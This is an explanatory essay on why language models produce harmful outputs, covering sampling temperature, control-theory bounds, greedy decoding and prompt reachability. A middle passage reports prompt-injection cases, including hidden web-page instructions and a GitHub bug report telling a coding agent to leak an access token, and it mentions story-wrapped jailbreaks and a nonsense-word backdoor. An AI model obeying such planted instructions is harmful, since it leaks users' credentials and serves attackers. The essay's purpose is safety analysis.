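# Sampling Randomness and Adversarial Inputs as Sources of Language Model Failure

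## How language models choose words, and three kinds of failure

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that continues whatever text it receives, called the prompt. Chatbots run on such models, and so do coding assistants and the "agents" that browse the web or edit files for a user. The same prompt can produce different answers because operators usually let a random number help choose each word. Most of that variation is harmless, and some of it is useful. But occasionally a model gives dangerous advice or takes a step its user didn't want. A random choice can go badly, or someone can write a prompt that makes the bad answer likely, and these two causes are easy to confuse. Operators set the amount of randomness and can turn it off, but they have no such setting for how the model turns prompts into text, which is a product of its training.

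### From scores to a drawn word

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At every step the model takes in all the text so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has already written, and computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. A logit can be negative, and the logits need not add up to anything in particular, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Before that step the operator can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature, T. For a token i with logit z_i:

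probability of i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to clean the bath with bleach and an ammonia spray together. (It is not, because the mixture gives off toxic gas.) To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only three tokens could begin the answer, with the invented logits below. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 20.09, 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to about 27.84. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities in the third column.

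| First token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | 72.1% | 88.1% | 100% |
| Never | 2 | 26.5% | 11.9% | 0 |
| Yes | −1 | 1.3% | 0.03% | 0 |

Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens. The odds favor "No" over "Yes" by about 55 to 1 at temperature 1 and by about 2,981 to 1 at temperature 0.5, so the dangerous opening goes from roughly one answer in 76 to one in 3,400. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, shows the same pattern in a customer-service case with four options. The least likely option, refusing the customer outright, has a 7.9% probability at temperature 2, 1.9% at temperature 1 and 0.1% at temperature 0.5.

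Temperature zero is a special case because the formula would divide by zero. Software that offers the setting usually skips the formula and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. As the temperature falls towards zero, that token's probability approaches 1 (unless two tokens tie for the highest logit), so people treat temperature zero and greedy decoding as the same thing.

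At any higher temperature, the next token is picked at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, pictures a line of length one, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as the probability the model gives that token. A dart lands at random on the line, and the piece it hits is the next token. The dart carries no information about language. In practice it is a number from a pseudo-random generator, so an operator who restarts the generator from the same state, with everything else held fixed, gets the same text again. This randomness is sampling noise, which operators introduce on purpose, and it is separate from numerical nondeterminism, the variation between identical runs that Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, trace to rounding in computer arithmetic.

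The model then adds the chosen token to the text, computes new logits, and repeats the process until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. In the bath example, once the model has chosen "Yes", it computes the next logits for an answer that begins with "Yes", and a reassuring explanation may well be the most likely continuation.

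The exponential of any number, however negative, is greater than zero. So at any temperature above zero the softmax gives every token a positive probability at every step, and every text of finite length has some chance of appearing, harmful ones included. Small chances also mount up over a long answer. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step; over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is then all but certain. (Most implausible tokens are merely out of place, so that calculation is about nonsense more than about danger.)

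Two common measures limit which outputs reach users. Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens before one is drawn. It keeps either a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k) or the smallest set whose combined probability reaches, say, 95% (top-p), and gives all others a probability of exactly zero. An output filter is a separate program, such as the guardrail classifier in *C-SafeGen* (2026), that sorts a model's output by level of risk so that the operator can withhold the riskiest.

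### Harmful answers and the probability of failure

Let F be the set of answers that count as harmful. Nobody can list every answer in F, so researchers use a judge to decide which answers belong to it. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), the judge can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, provided that it labels each answer harmful or harmless. The paper also requires that an answer with a harmful opening count as harmful however it continues, so a dangerous recipe followed by an apology still belongs to F. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for checking models, has no such rule and judges only the finished answer. The choice of judge affects the measured failure rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues,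 2026) used a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would make F larger and very likely raise every failure rate the paper reports.

Once F is fixed, each prompt x has a per-prompt failure probability, p(x), the chance that one answer to x falls in F under a given decoding setting:

p(x) = sum of P(y | x) over all answers y in F

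Here P(y | x) is the probability of answer y given prompt x, the product described above. If the harmful answers to the bath question are exactly those that open with "Yes", then p(x) is 1.3% at temperature 1, 0.03% at temperature 0.5, and zero under greedy decoding. Rounding aside, p(x) is always 0 or 1 under greedy decoding, because each prompt has exactly one answer, which is either in F or outside it.

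For models with safety training, p(x) is often tiny and therefore hard to detect. For some requests in the experiments of Angell and colleagues, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. By the standard statistical formula that Nazeri and colleagues use, a thousand harmless answers in a row to one prompt show, with 99% confidence, only that p(x) is below about 0.5%. A popular chatbot answers so many prompts that a rate below this limit could still produce many failures.

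### Average use and the worst prompt

A single p(x) describes a single prompt, and a developer wants to say something about the model. One way is to average. Let D be the distribution of prompts in ordinary use, so that D(x) is the share of all requests that consist of prompt x. The average failure probability is then

average = sum of D(x) · p(x) over all prompts x

and it answers a practical question, namely how many harmful answers to expect. Angell and colleagues give the arithmetic for a service with a million requests a day: if each has a failure probability of one in a million, the service produces one harmful answer a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%.)

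The other way is to look for the highest value. Let X be the set of allowed prompts, meaning every text that the system would accept. The worst-case failure probability is

worst case = largest p(x) over all prompts x in X

and D appears nowhere in it.

The only difference between the average and worst-case failure probabilities is that the average weights each prompt by how often people send it. The average therefore depends on the users as well as the model, and can change when the users do even if the model stays the same. If a developer states that the worst-case failure probability is below one in a million, a single allowed prompt with a higher p(x) makes the statement false, however strange that prompt is and however unlikely anyone is to find it by accident.

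Suppose there are a million allowed prompts, all equally common, and one always produces a harmful answer while the others never do. The average probability of harm is then one in a million, even though the worst case is 1. Somebody who sends the bad prompt on purpose is not drawing from D, and for that person the model fails every time. A low average does limit how common bad prompts can be. With an average of one in a million, at most one request in 10,000 can have a p(x) of 1% or more, since otherwise those requests alone would push the average higher. But a low average doesn't limit how bad a sufficiently rare prompt can be. A low worst case, however, guarantees a low average, because the average can never exceed the worst case, whoever the users are.

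Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that developers train models to minimise expected loss, an average that leaves room for very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs. They follow up Wu and Hilton (2024), who studied small models on randomly drawn prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The models used greedy decoding, so only the choice of prompt was random. The outputs they studied came up between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. Wu and Hilton cared about such rare outputs because an adversary can make the rare inputs common.

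Some published figures that sound like worst cases actually describe a distribution of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines "worst-query risk" as the largest failure probability among n prompts sampled from a distribution. This risk grows with n, but it doesn't cover prompts that the distribution would hardly ever produce. Wadhwa and colleagues tested models on a distribution of adversarial instructions. They called an instruction risky if the chance of a bad answer passed a chosen threshold, and certified with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the instructions were risky for every model and task they tried. This result is severe, but it still describes a distribution rather than a worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) deliberately aims for a standard between the two. It trains image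 classifiers to withstand most disturbances of a picture rather than all of them, because requiring all of them reduces ordinary accuracy too much.

The true worst case is hard to measure because X is so large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of just twenty tokens, and real prompts run to thousands. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a method that adapts a tool for keeping machines within safe limits, disclaims any worst-case guarantee because that would require a classifier that correctly identifies safe text for all possible prompts and answers.

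### Three kinds of failure

The bath question is an example of a bad draw on an ordinary prompt. The user wants honest advice and the model's most likely answers are correct, but one time in 76 it samples the wrong answer, "Yes". Asking again would almost certainly produce the right answer.

A systematic failure on an ordinary prompt looks the same to the person who receives it. Suppose someone with a two-day-old cold tells a model they plan to take leftover antibiotics and asks whether that sounds sensible. The model agrees. It also agrees on the next run, and at temperature zero, because its training has made agreement likely after a message like that. Here p(x) is close to 1, so asking again does not help.

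Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured where models' errors fall between these two cases. They ran the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split each model's error into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which does not. The share of error due to variance ranges from zero, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to one, when no mistake is consistent. The models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, mostly fell in between, and the share due to variance rose as the models reasoned for longer. On the multiple-choice tests, though, each run also had different worked examples in the prompt, so part of the measured variance comes from the input and not from sampling noise. Real failures will often be mixed too, as when p(x) = 0.4 and the failure is neither a rare draw nor a consistent response to the prompt.

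In a failure caused by an adversarial input, unlike the other kinds, someone chose all or part of the prompt to make a harmful answer more likely. The attacker may be the user, who might wrap a forbidden request in a made-up story to get the model to comply, or may be someone else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which a hostile user types the instruction, from indirect injection, in which an outsider plants it in material that the system later reads while serving a well-meaning user.

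An everyday example of indirect prompt injection is a request to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to send the user to another site. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found similar instructions 1,262 times, all on one host. Across 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, they confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems, about 70% of them in parts of a page that browsers don't display. Many were pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away from a site's content. In tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text.

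Files and bug reports can also carry instructions aimed at a model. In July 2026 somebody filed what looked like a routine bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's own AI agent to copy an access token to a place where it could leak. Nakibly and Babo (2026) found the report in a survey of about 145 million items on the site, described in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*. Such attacks are rare there, at about one in 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments, and most of the hidden text addressed to AI came from projects coordinating their own agents. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks from issues and pull requests against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Without the hidden comments, none of the five models carried out any.

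A user who asks for a summary of a page has sent an ordinary request, but the model's input is that request plus the page. So x must stand for everything the model reads, and the set of allowed prompts must include anything a stranger could put on a page or in a file that an agent might open.

There are three competing views of how sampling noise and adversarial inputs are related. On the first, sampling text is like running a machine under unbounded noise (random disturbance with no maximum size), so a model that keeps drawing tokens at random must eventually fail. On the second, harmful prompts exist even when the operator turns sampling off, because they arise from how the model maps prompts to text. On the third, random failures and attacks come from the same low-probability outputs, which sampling rarely produces by chance and an attacker tries to make more likely.

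## The case for treating sampled text as a system under unbounded noise

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a machine within limits despite outside disturbances. The first view, that a model which keeps sampling must eventually fail, is based on control theory's results about random disturbances. The argument is easiest to follow when applied first to a robot and then to a chatbot.

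### Why a noisy machine must leave a bounded safe set

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a four-legged robot walking along a path one metre wide. The robot has a state, x, which here means its position and heading. At each step a controller (the program that steers) reads the state and picks an action, u. The next state is then

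x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + w_k

where f is the part of the motion that engineers can predict and w_k is a fresh random disturbance. Engineers often assume that w_k is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the familiar bell curve. Large values are very rare, but there is no largest possible value, so the noise is unbounded. The safe set is the collection of acceptable states, in this case every position on the path.

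If the safe set is bounded, there is a fixed d > 0 such that every step has a probability of at least d of leaving the set, whatever the state and action.

To see why, consider only the robot's sideways position. The action decides where the bell curve for the next position is centred, but has no effect on how wide the curve is. A bell curve gives a path of fixed width the most probability when its centre lies in the middle of the path, so the controller can do no better than aim there. Even then, a little of each tail lies beyond the edge. If the path has width L and the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability in the two tails is

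d = 2 · (1 − Φ(L / 2σ))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. This is positive for any finite L and any σ above zero, and neither x nor u appears in it. The same proof works for any bounded safe set. Pick a direction in which the noise acts, and the set fits between two parallel walls a finite distance apart. A machine that jumps past either wall has left the set.

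To survive N steps, the machine has to survive each one. Given that it has survived so far, its chance of surviving the next step is at most 1 − d, because the new disturbance doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier. Multiplying these chances together gives

chance of staying safe for N steps ≤ (1 − d)^N

and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as N grows. On the one-metre path, a standard deviation slightly above 10 centimetres makes d about one in a million. Over a million steps the chance of staying on the path is then at most 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, which leaves at least a 63% chance of failure. After three million steps the chance of failure is at least 95%, and after five million it is at least 99.3%. Cosner and colleagues draw the same conclusion in a remark: over an unlimited period, a system with unbounded disturbances leaves a bounded set with probability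 1, because sooner or later one disturbance is large enough to force it out in a single step.

The proof gives no reason to expect failure soon. If the noise on the path were half as strong, d would fall from one in a million to roughly 1 in 10^22. A controller that re-centred the robot perfectly a million times a second would then keep it on the path for more than 200 million years on average.

The proof also needs the safe set to be bounded, at least in one direction in which the noise acts. A robot that only has to avoid a cliff edge can keep walking away from it, and the risk falls as the distance grows. Suppose its chance of going over is 1/4 on the first step, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. Every step carries some risk, yet the chance of surviving for ever is exactly one half. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, say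 that unbounded noise makes permanent safety impossible and leave out this condition, although the remark they cite for it, by Cosner and colleagues, includes it. (Their own experiments use a path of finite width, so the conclusion holds there.)

When noise is bounded, a machine can stay safe forever. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) studied machines whose disturbances stay within a known range. They proved that such a machine has a positive chance of permanent safety, from at least one starting state, exactly when the safe set contains a core that no possible disturbance can push it out of. In one of their examples, the safe set is a disc and the core fills a tenth of it. From one starting point outside the core, they certified with 99.9% confidence that the machine has at least a 94% chance of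 staying safe forever. It needs two steps to reach the core, each with at least a 97% chance of success, and then it stays there. Under Gaussian noise, a bounded safe set has no such core, because a single disturbance can carry the machine out from anywhere.

### An exception for machines that react continuously

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, by Andrew Clark (2020; published in Automatica in 2021), seemed to offer a much stronger guarantee. According to its theorem, machines that move and correct themselves continuously instead of in steps would be almost surely safe despite Gaussian noise, meaning that their probability of ever failing would be zero.

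The theorem uses a barrier function, h, which assigns each state a safety margin that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A controller satisfies the theorem's condition if the average rate of change of h is always at least −h, so the smaller the margin is, the more slowly it may shrink. Without noise, this keeps the system inside the safe set, because the margin always takes at least a fixed time to halve and so never reaches zero.

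The theorem fails when there is noise. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes it with one of the simplest random processes, an uncontrolled particle moving along a line by Brownian motion, which is continuous Gaussian noise. The particle is safe while its position x is above zero, and h = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is greater than −x whenever x is positive, so the theorem's condition holds and the particle should never pass zero. But the bell curve for its position keeps spreading. A particle that starts at x = 1 has a 16% chance of being below zero after one unit of time, and that chance climbs towards one half.

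The proof contains a subtle mistake. Clark divided time into intervals at the moments when the margin crosses a chosen level, then argued from each interval to the next. But a Brownian path that reaches a level immediately crosses it again infinitely many times, so all the dividing moments coincide and the argument never gets past the first. In *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’*, Clark (2025) agreed that the theorem is incorrect.

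A different barrier condition restores the guarantee. It uses a function B, such as 1/h, that grows to infinity as the machine nears the edge, and it limits how fast B may rise on average. The 2021 paper had a theorem about this kind of barrier too, with the same faulty style of proof, but here the theorem turned out to be true, and So and colleagues found a proof that works. For B = 1/h the condition amounts to

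average rate of change of h ≥ σ² / h − (a term that vanishes at the edge)

where σ is now the strength of the noise in the margin. So the controller has to push the machine away from the edge, and the push has to grow without limit as the margin shrinks. With σ = 1, the required push is about 100 at a margin of 0.01 and about 10,000 at a margin of 0.0001. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems and Safety-critical Control Designs* (2022) gives a looser condition, which lets B grow in proportion to its own size. For B = 1/h, though, this still requires a push of about σ²/h near the edge.

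Unlimited control is not enough for the guarantee, as So and colleagues showed. Some control theorists had concluded that it was what made the guarantee possible. If σ is constant and the push is 1/√h, where h is the margin, the push grows without limit as the margin shrinks (it is 10 at a margin of 0.01 and 100 at 0.0001), yet the machine has a positive chance of reaching the edge. The push must grow quickly enough compared with the noise, and a push of σ²/(2h) is just enough to keep the machine from ever reaching the edge.

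None of this helps a machine that moves in steps. In continuous time, the machine can't jump, so the controller can push harder as it gets closer to the edge. In discrete time, the controller chooses an action, the disturbance arrives, and the machine lands where the two together put it, with no chance for the controller to respond in between. Unlimited strength doesn't help either, because the proof for discrete time already allows any action. A stronger push only moves the centre of the bell curve, and a very strong push away from one edge of the path sends the machine over the other. Language models write one token at a time, so the discrete case applies to them.

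### Guarantees with a time limit

Nobody can guarantee that a system under unbounded noise will stay safe forever, so control theorists instead limit its probability of failing within K steps. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) traces this method to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s. Cosner and colleagues adapted it to barrier functions.

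Suppose the margin h can never exceed some maximum M, and the controller always picks actions for which the expected margin after the next step is at least α times the present margin, with α slightly below 1. Then

chance of failure within K steps ≤ 1 − α^K · h(x_0) / M

where h(x_0) is the margin at the start. The proof rests on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. A gambler who starts with $10, can't borrow, and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a 10% chance of ever holding $100. In place of the gambler's fortune, consider the quantity

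W_k = M / α^K − h(x_k) / α^k

W is never negative during the K steps, because h is at most M, and the controller's actions keep its expected value from rising. If the machine leaves the safe set, h turns negative and W exceeds M / α^K. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this is at most W_0 α^K / M, which is the bound above.

With α = 0.999 and the largest possible starting margin, the bound is 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000. By 10,000 steps it is above 99.99%, which is too high to be useful to an engineer. Real machines may do much better than the bound. Cosner and colleagues found it quite conservative when they simulated a controller keeping an object inside a square. Fushimi and colleagues derive tighter bounds by replacing the straight-line dependence on the starting margin with a curve. They also extend the method to unbounded safe regions, which engineers need for tasks such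 as avoiding an obstacle.

Mestres and colleagues use the probability of a safe step instead of the expected margin. If the controller can always find an action that keeps the machine safe on the next step with probability at least 1 − δ, then the chance of surviving H steps is at least (1 − δ)^H. This lower bound on survival has the same form as the upper bound in the exit argument. With δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, it guarantees only a 12% chance of survival, but in simulations with 400 runs for each version of the controller, far fewer runs failed than the 88% it allows. In a small test with a real four-legged robot on a slanted, slippery ramp, one of their controllers kept the robot within limits in four out of five runs, while a controller that ignored the noise consistently let it slide out.

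Solving the formula for δ shows that a 95% chance of surviving 20 steps requires a δ of at most about 0.26%. The same chance over a million steps requires a δ of at most about 5 in 100 million.

### Writing a sampled token as a score plus noise

There is no bell curve in a language model, so the comparison needs some way to separate token sampling into a fixed calculation and a random disturbance. The Gumbel-max trick does this exactly. It gives each token i its own random number, G_i, drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). About 97% of Gumbel values lie between −1.5 and 4, but there is no largest possible value. The next token is then

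the token i with the largest value of z_i / T + G_i

where z_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature.

This rule picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Write a_i for z_i / T, and S for the sum of exp(a_j) over all tokens j. Token i wins with a score of x if its own score is x and every other score is lower. The chance that token j scores below x is exp(−exp(a_j) · exp(−x)). Multiplying these chances for all the rivals by the probability density of token i's own score at x gives

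exp(a_i) · exp(−x) · exp(−S · exp(−x))

The last step is to add this up over every possible winning score x. Substituting t = exp(−x) turns the sum into the integral of exp(a_i) · exp(−S · t) for t from zero to infinity, which equals exp(a_i) / S, the softmax formula.

In the bath-cleaning example, the logit of the dangerous answer "Yes" was 4 below that of "No" and 3 below that of "Never". At temperature 1, "Yes" is sampled only when its noise exceeds that of "No" by more than 4 and that of "Never" by more than 3, which happens 1.3% of the time, as before. Multiplying every score by T doesn't change which one is largest, so the rule is the same as choosing the largest z_i + T · G_i. Temperature is therefore the strength of the noise, like σ in the robot example. At temperature zero there is no noise, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

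Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, describe text generation in this way and point out that once the noise values are fixed, the whole text follows from them. They also show that, in a rule of this form, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax, so Gaussian noise would give slightly different probabilities. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built the rule into two working models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. By replaying the same noise after changing one word, they could see how a story about a Captain Lyra would have continued if the model had named the captain Maeve. Both groups wanted to know what a model would have written under other circumstances, and neither used the noise to argue that a model must eventually fail. (The dart from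 the previous section yields the same probabilities from a bounded random number, so the safety argument really depends on every token having a positive probability.)

*BarrierSteer* makes the connection with control theory explicit. At each step the model turns the text so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it later computes the logits. Each sampled token then leads to a new hidden state. *BarrierSteer* treats this process as a system that moves randomly from state to state, and adjusts the hidden state whenever it leaves the region that a trained classifier classifies as safe. Ordinary decoding offers no formal guarantee of staying in a safe region, so the method in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) keeps a chosen distance from the region's edge.

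| | Robot on a path | Sampled text |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and heading | The prompt and all tokens so far |
| Action | A steering command | A correction to the model's hidden state |
| Noise | Gaussian, with strength σ | Gumbel, with strength T |
| Safe set | Positions on the path | Texts that the judge labels harmless |

### What carries over to text

Softmax sampling is the most direct parallel to unbounded noise because it leaves a positive chance of harm in every answer. A correction to the hidden state changes the logits, just as a steering command moves the centre of the bell curve, but the model still draws its token afterwards. The logits remain finite however strong the correction is, so the chance of a harmful answer stays above zero unless the operator truncates the distribution. This holds even if the classifier behind the correction never makes a mistake.

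Failure is certain eventually if its chance at each step never drops below a fixed positive floor. A chance that is merely positive at each step may not be enough, as the robot walking away from the cliff showed. A model whose logits stay within a fixed range has such a floor, although it can be extraordinarily small. The exit argument then applies with whole answers as the steps. If every answer has at least a chance d of being harmful, whatever the prompt and earlier answers, then the chance that N answers are all harmless is at most (1 − d)^N. For a service that gives a million answers a day, with d at one in a million, the chance of a full week without a harmful answer is below 0.1%. Better training can lower d and postpone failure, perhaps for a very long time. But as long as d stays above zero, a service that runs forever will almost surely produce a harmful answer.

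On this view, a developer who samples can't guarantee that a model will never give a harmful answer. The developer can instead offer the kind of guarantee that control theorists give, which states the chance of failure over a given number of answers and holds only at a particular temperature. Under the formula from Mestres and colleagues, a 95% chance of no harmful answer in a million requires each answer to have a failure probability of at most about 5 in 100 million. To establish a rate that low with 99% confidence by sampling alone, a developer would need about 90 million harmless answers in a row.

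## The case that harmful prompts remain when sampling is turned off

The exit argument does not apply to a model run at temperature zero. Nothing is drawn at random, so no random disturbance can move an answer into F, the set of harmful answers. If a model gives harmless greedy answers to a thousand questions, it will give the same answers to those questions later, apart from any numerical nondeterminism. But the exit argument shows only that unbounded noise is enough to make a model fail eventually. A model without noise can also fail if someone sends it a prompt to which its one answer is harmful.

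### A fixed function from prompts to answers

Since each prompt x has exactly one greedy answer, the decoder is a function in the mathematical sense, and g(x) can stand for its answer to x. The model is safe against every prompt exactly when

g(x) is not in F, for every x in X

where X is the set of allowed prompts. No probability appears in this condition, and a single prompt with a harmful answer breaks it. Setting the temperature to zero gives the operator a fixed function, but nothing about the setting makes that function avoid F.

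Some functions avoid F. A model that gives the same polite refusal to every prompt is safe but useless. A useful model would also be safe behind an output filter that recognised every harmful answer, since g can stand for the whole system, including the filter. The argument therefore shows only that turning off sampling is no reason to think harmful prompts don't exist, not that they must exist.

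Either source of failure can occur without the other. A model could have a 0.1% chance of failing on every prompt at temperature 1, always because it sampled one unlikely token. Greedy decoding would prevent all of these failures. Someone could also train a model to almost always give a harmful answer when the prompt contains a certain nonsense word, and to behave perfectly otherwise. That model would be just as dangerous under greedy decoding.

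Making answers repeatable does not prevent failures either. If an operator kept the temperature at 1 but restarted the pseudo-random generator from the same state for every request, each prompt would have exactly one answer. For some prompts, that answer would come from a bad draw, and everyone who sent that prompt would get it.

### Three prompts and one decisive token

Suppose a model either refuses or complies in its first token, and complying always leads to a harmful answer. A prompt's failure probability is then the probability of the complying token. The table gives invented figures for three prompts.

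| Prompt | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Moderately effective attack | 0.6 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Highly effective attack | 0.95 | 0.997 | 1 |

Halving the temperature squares the odds, as in the bath-cleaning example. The odds in favor of harm rise from 1.5 to 2.25 for the moderately effective attack and from 19 to 361 for the highly effective one. For the ordinary request, they fall from 1 in 999 to about 1 in a million. As the temperature approaches zero, odds above 1 grow without limit and odds below 1 approach zero. Greedy decoding therefore rounds each probability to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so the ordinary request never produces harm and both attacks always succeed.

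Whether turning sampling off is an improvement depends on who sends the prompts. If 99.9% of requests are ordinary and the two attacks make up 0.05% each, the average failure probability falls from about 0.18% to 0.1%. If the three prompts are equally common, it rises from 52% to 67%. The worst-case failure probability rises from 95% to 100% in both cases.

Rounding can also work against an attacker. If an attack makes the model fail with probability 0.4 under sampling, the attacker can keep trying until it works. Under greedy decoding, the same attack would never succeed. Turning off sampling therefore removes attacks that depend on chance, and the attacker has to find a different prompt.

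The rounding is exact only because a single token with two options determines the outcome. In a long answer the model makes many choices, and greedy decoding takes the most likely option at each one without regard to the answer as a whole. Suppose an answer is harmful only if the model makes ten wrong choices in a row, each with a probability of 55%. Sampling would produce the harmful answer with a probability of 0.55^10, or about 0.25%, which is one in 400 answers. Greedy decoding would produce it every time, because the wrong choice is the most likely option at each step.

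A prompt that usually produces harm under sampling can also be refused under greedy decoding. Suppose a model opens cautiously with probability 0.6 and eagerly with probability 0.4. An eager opening always leads to harm, and a cautious one leads to a refusal 55% of the time and to harm otherwise. The failure probability under sampling is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.45, or 0.67, but the greedy decoder opens cautiously and then refuses. For long answers, a prompt's failure probability at temperature 1 therefore doesn't determine whether the greedy decoder will fail, so greedy decoding has to be tested directly.

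### How far a short prompt can steer a model

Whether real models have harmful prompts at temperature zero is an empirical question. In *What's the Magic Word?*, an early study of what prompts can do at that setting, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied control theory, treating the model as the machine and the prompt as the steering command. They set the temperature to zero to isolate steering from sampling noise. They investigated which outputs are reachable, meaning that some allowed prompt makes the model produce them.

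Researchers tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, a search program looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, when placed in front of the passage, would make a chosen target token the model's top choice for the next token.

In the first experiment, the target was the token that actually came next in the article. Across 5,000 passages, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time on every model. In the second, Bhargava and colleagues took 25 passages and tried to reach each of the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely. They succeeded at least 85% of the time. The targets in both experiments were mostly tokens that the model already rated as fairly likely, which made them easier to reach. So in a third experiment they picked targets evenly from the whole ranking, from the most likely token to the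 least likely, and the success rate on Falcon-7b dropped to 46%.

That last experiment is nevertheless the most relevant to safety. Among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens needed prompts about as long as likely ones, and a few of the least likely tokens took four prompt tokens or fewer. Safety training works largely by making bad outputs unlikely. If a token's probability is only weakly related to how hard it is to reach, making an output very unlikely on ordinary prompts may not stop an attacker from producing it.

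All three success rates are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, which allows about 1.5 × 10^48 ten-token prompts, and no program can try more than a tiny fraction of them. However, the tests used encyclopedia passages and single-token targets, while a harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, all of which a greedy decoder would have to choose.

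The paper also proves a result in the other direction. It concerns self-attention, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information, and says that a target is unreachable if

push of the fixed text away from the target > k · γ

where k is the number of prompt tokens and γ is a number that depends on the fixed text, the model's weights and the largest size that a prompt token's vector can have. In other words, k prompt tokens have only so much influence, and a fixed text that pulls hard enough in another direction will overpower them. Each added token raises the limit by the same amount, though, so the theorem rules out less and less as prompts get longer. It also applies to one layer at a time, and its target is an exact list of numbers rather than a word.

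### A theorem that every output has an input

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. If a model were surjective, then for any harmful text, some input would make the model produce it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that the networks inside most modern language models are surjective, with one important restriction on what counts as an input.

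The proof depends on a common piece of engineering. Each layer of such a network takes in a list of numbers, computes a correction and adds the correction to the original list. Before computing the correction, the layer rescales the list to a standard size (engineers call this layer normalisation), so however large the input is, the correction can't exceed some maximum size M. The layer is therefore

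g(x) = x + c(x), where the size of c(x) is at most M

and c changes smoothly as x changes.

Such a layer can produce any output y, as the case of a single number in place of a list shows. The correction can add or subtract at most M, so the input y − M gives an output of at most y, and the input y + M gives an output of at least y. Since the output changes without jumps as the input moves from y − M to y + M, some input in that range gives exactly y.

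For lists of numbers, Jiang and Haghtalab apply Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to the map that sends x to y − c(x). By this theorem, any continuous map of a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Because c is bounded, the map sends a large enough ball into itself, so some x satisfies x = y − c(x). Then x + c(x) = y, so the input x produces y. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, so the result extends to the whole network.

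The argument barely depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For the complete network, the result holds for all weights except possibly a set with zero volume, which a training run has practically no chance of landing on. Safety training changes which inputs lead to a given harmful output, but it can't remove all of them.

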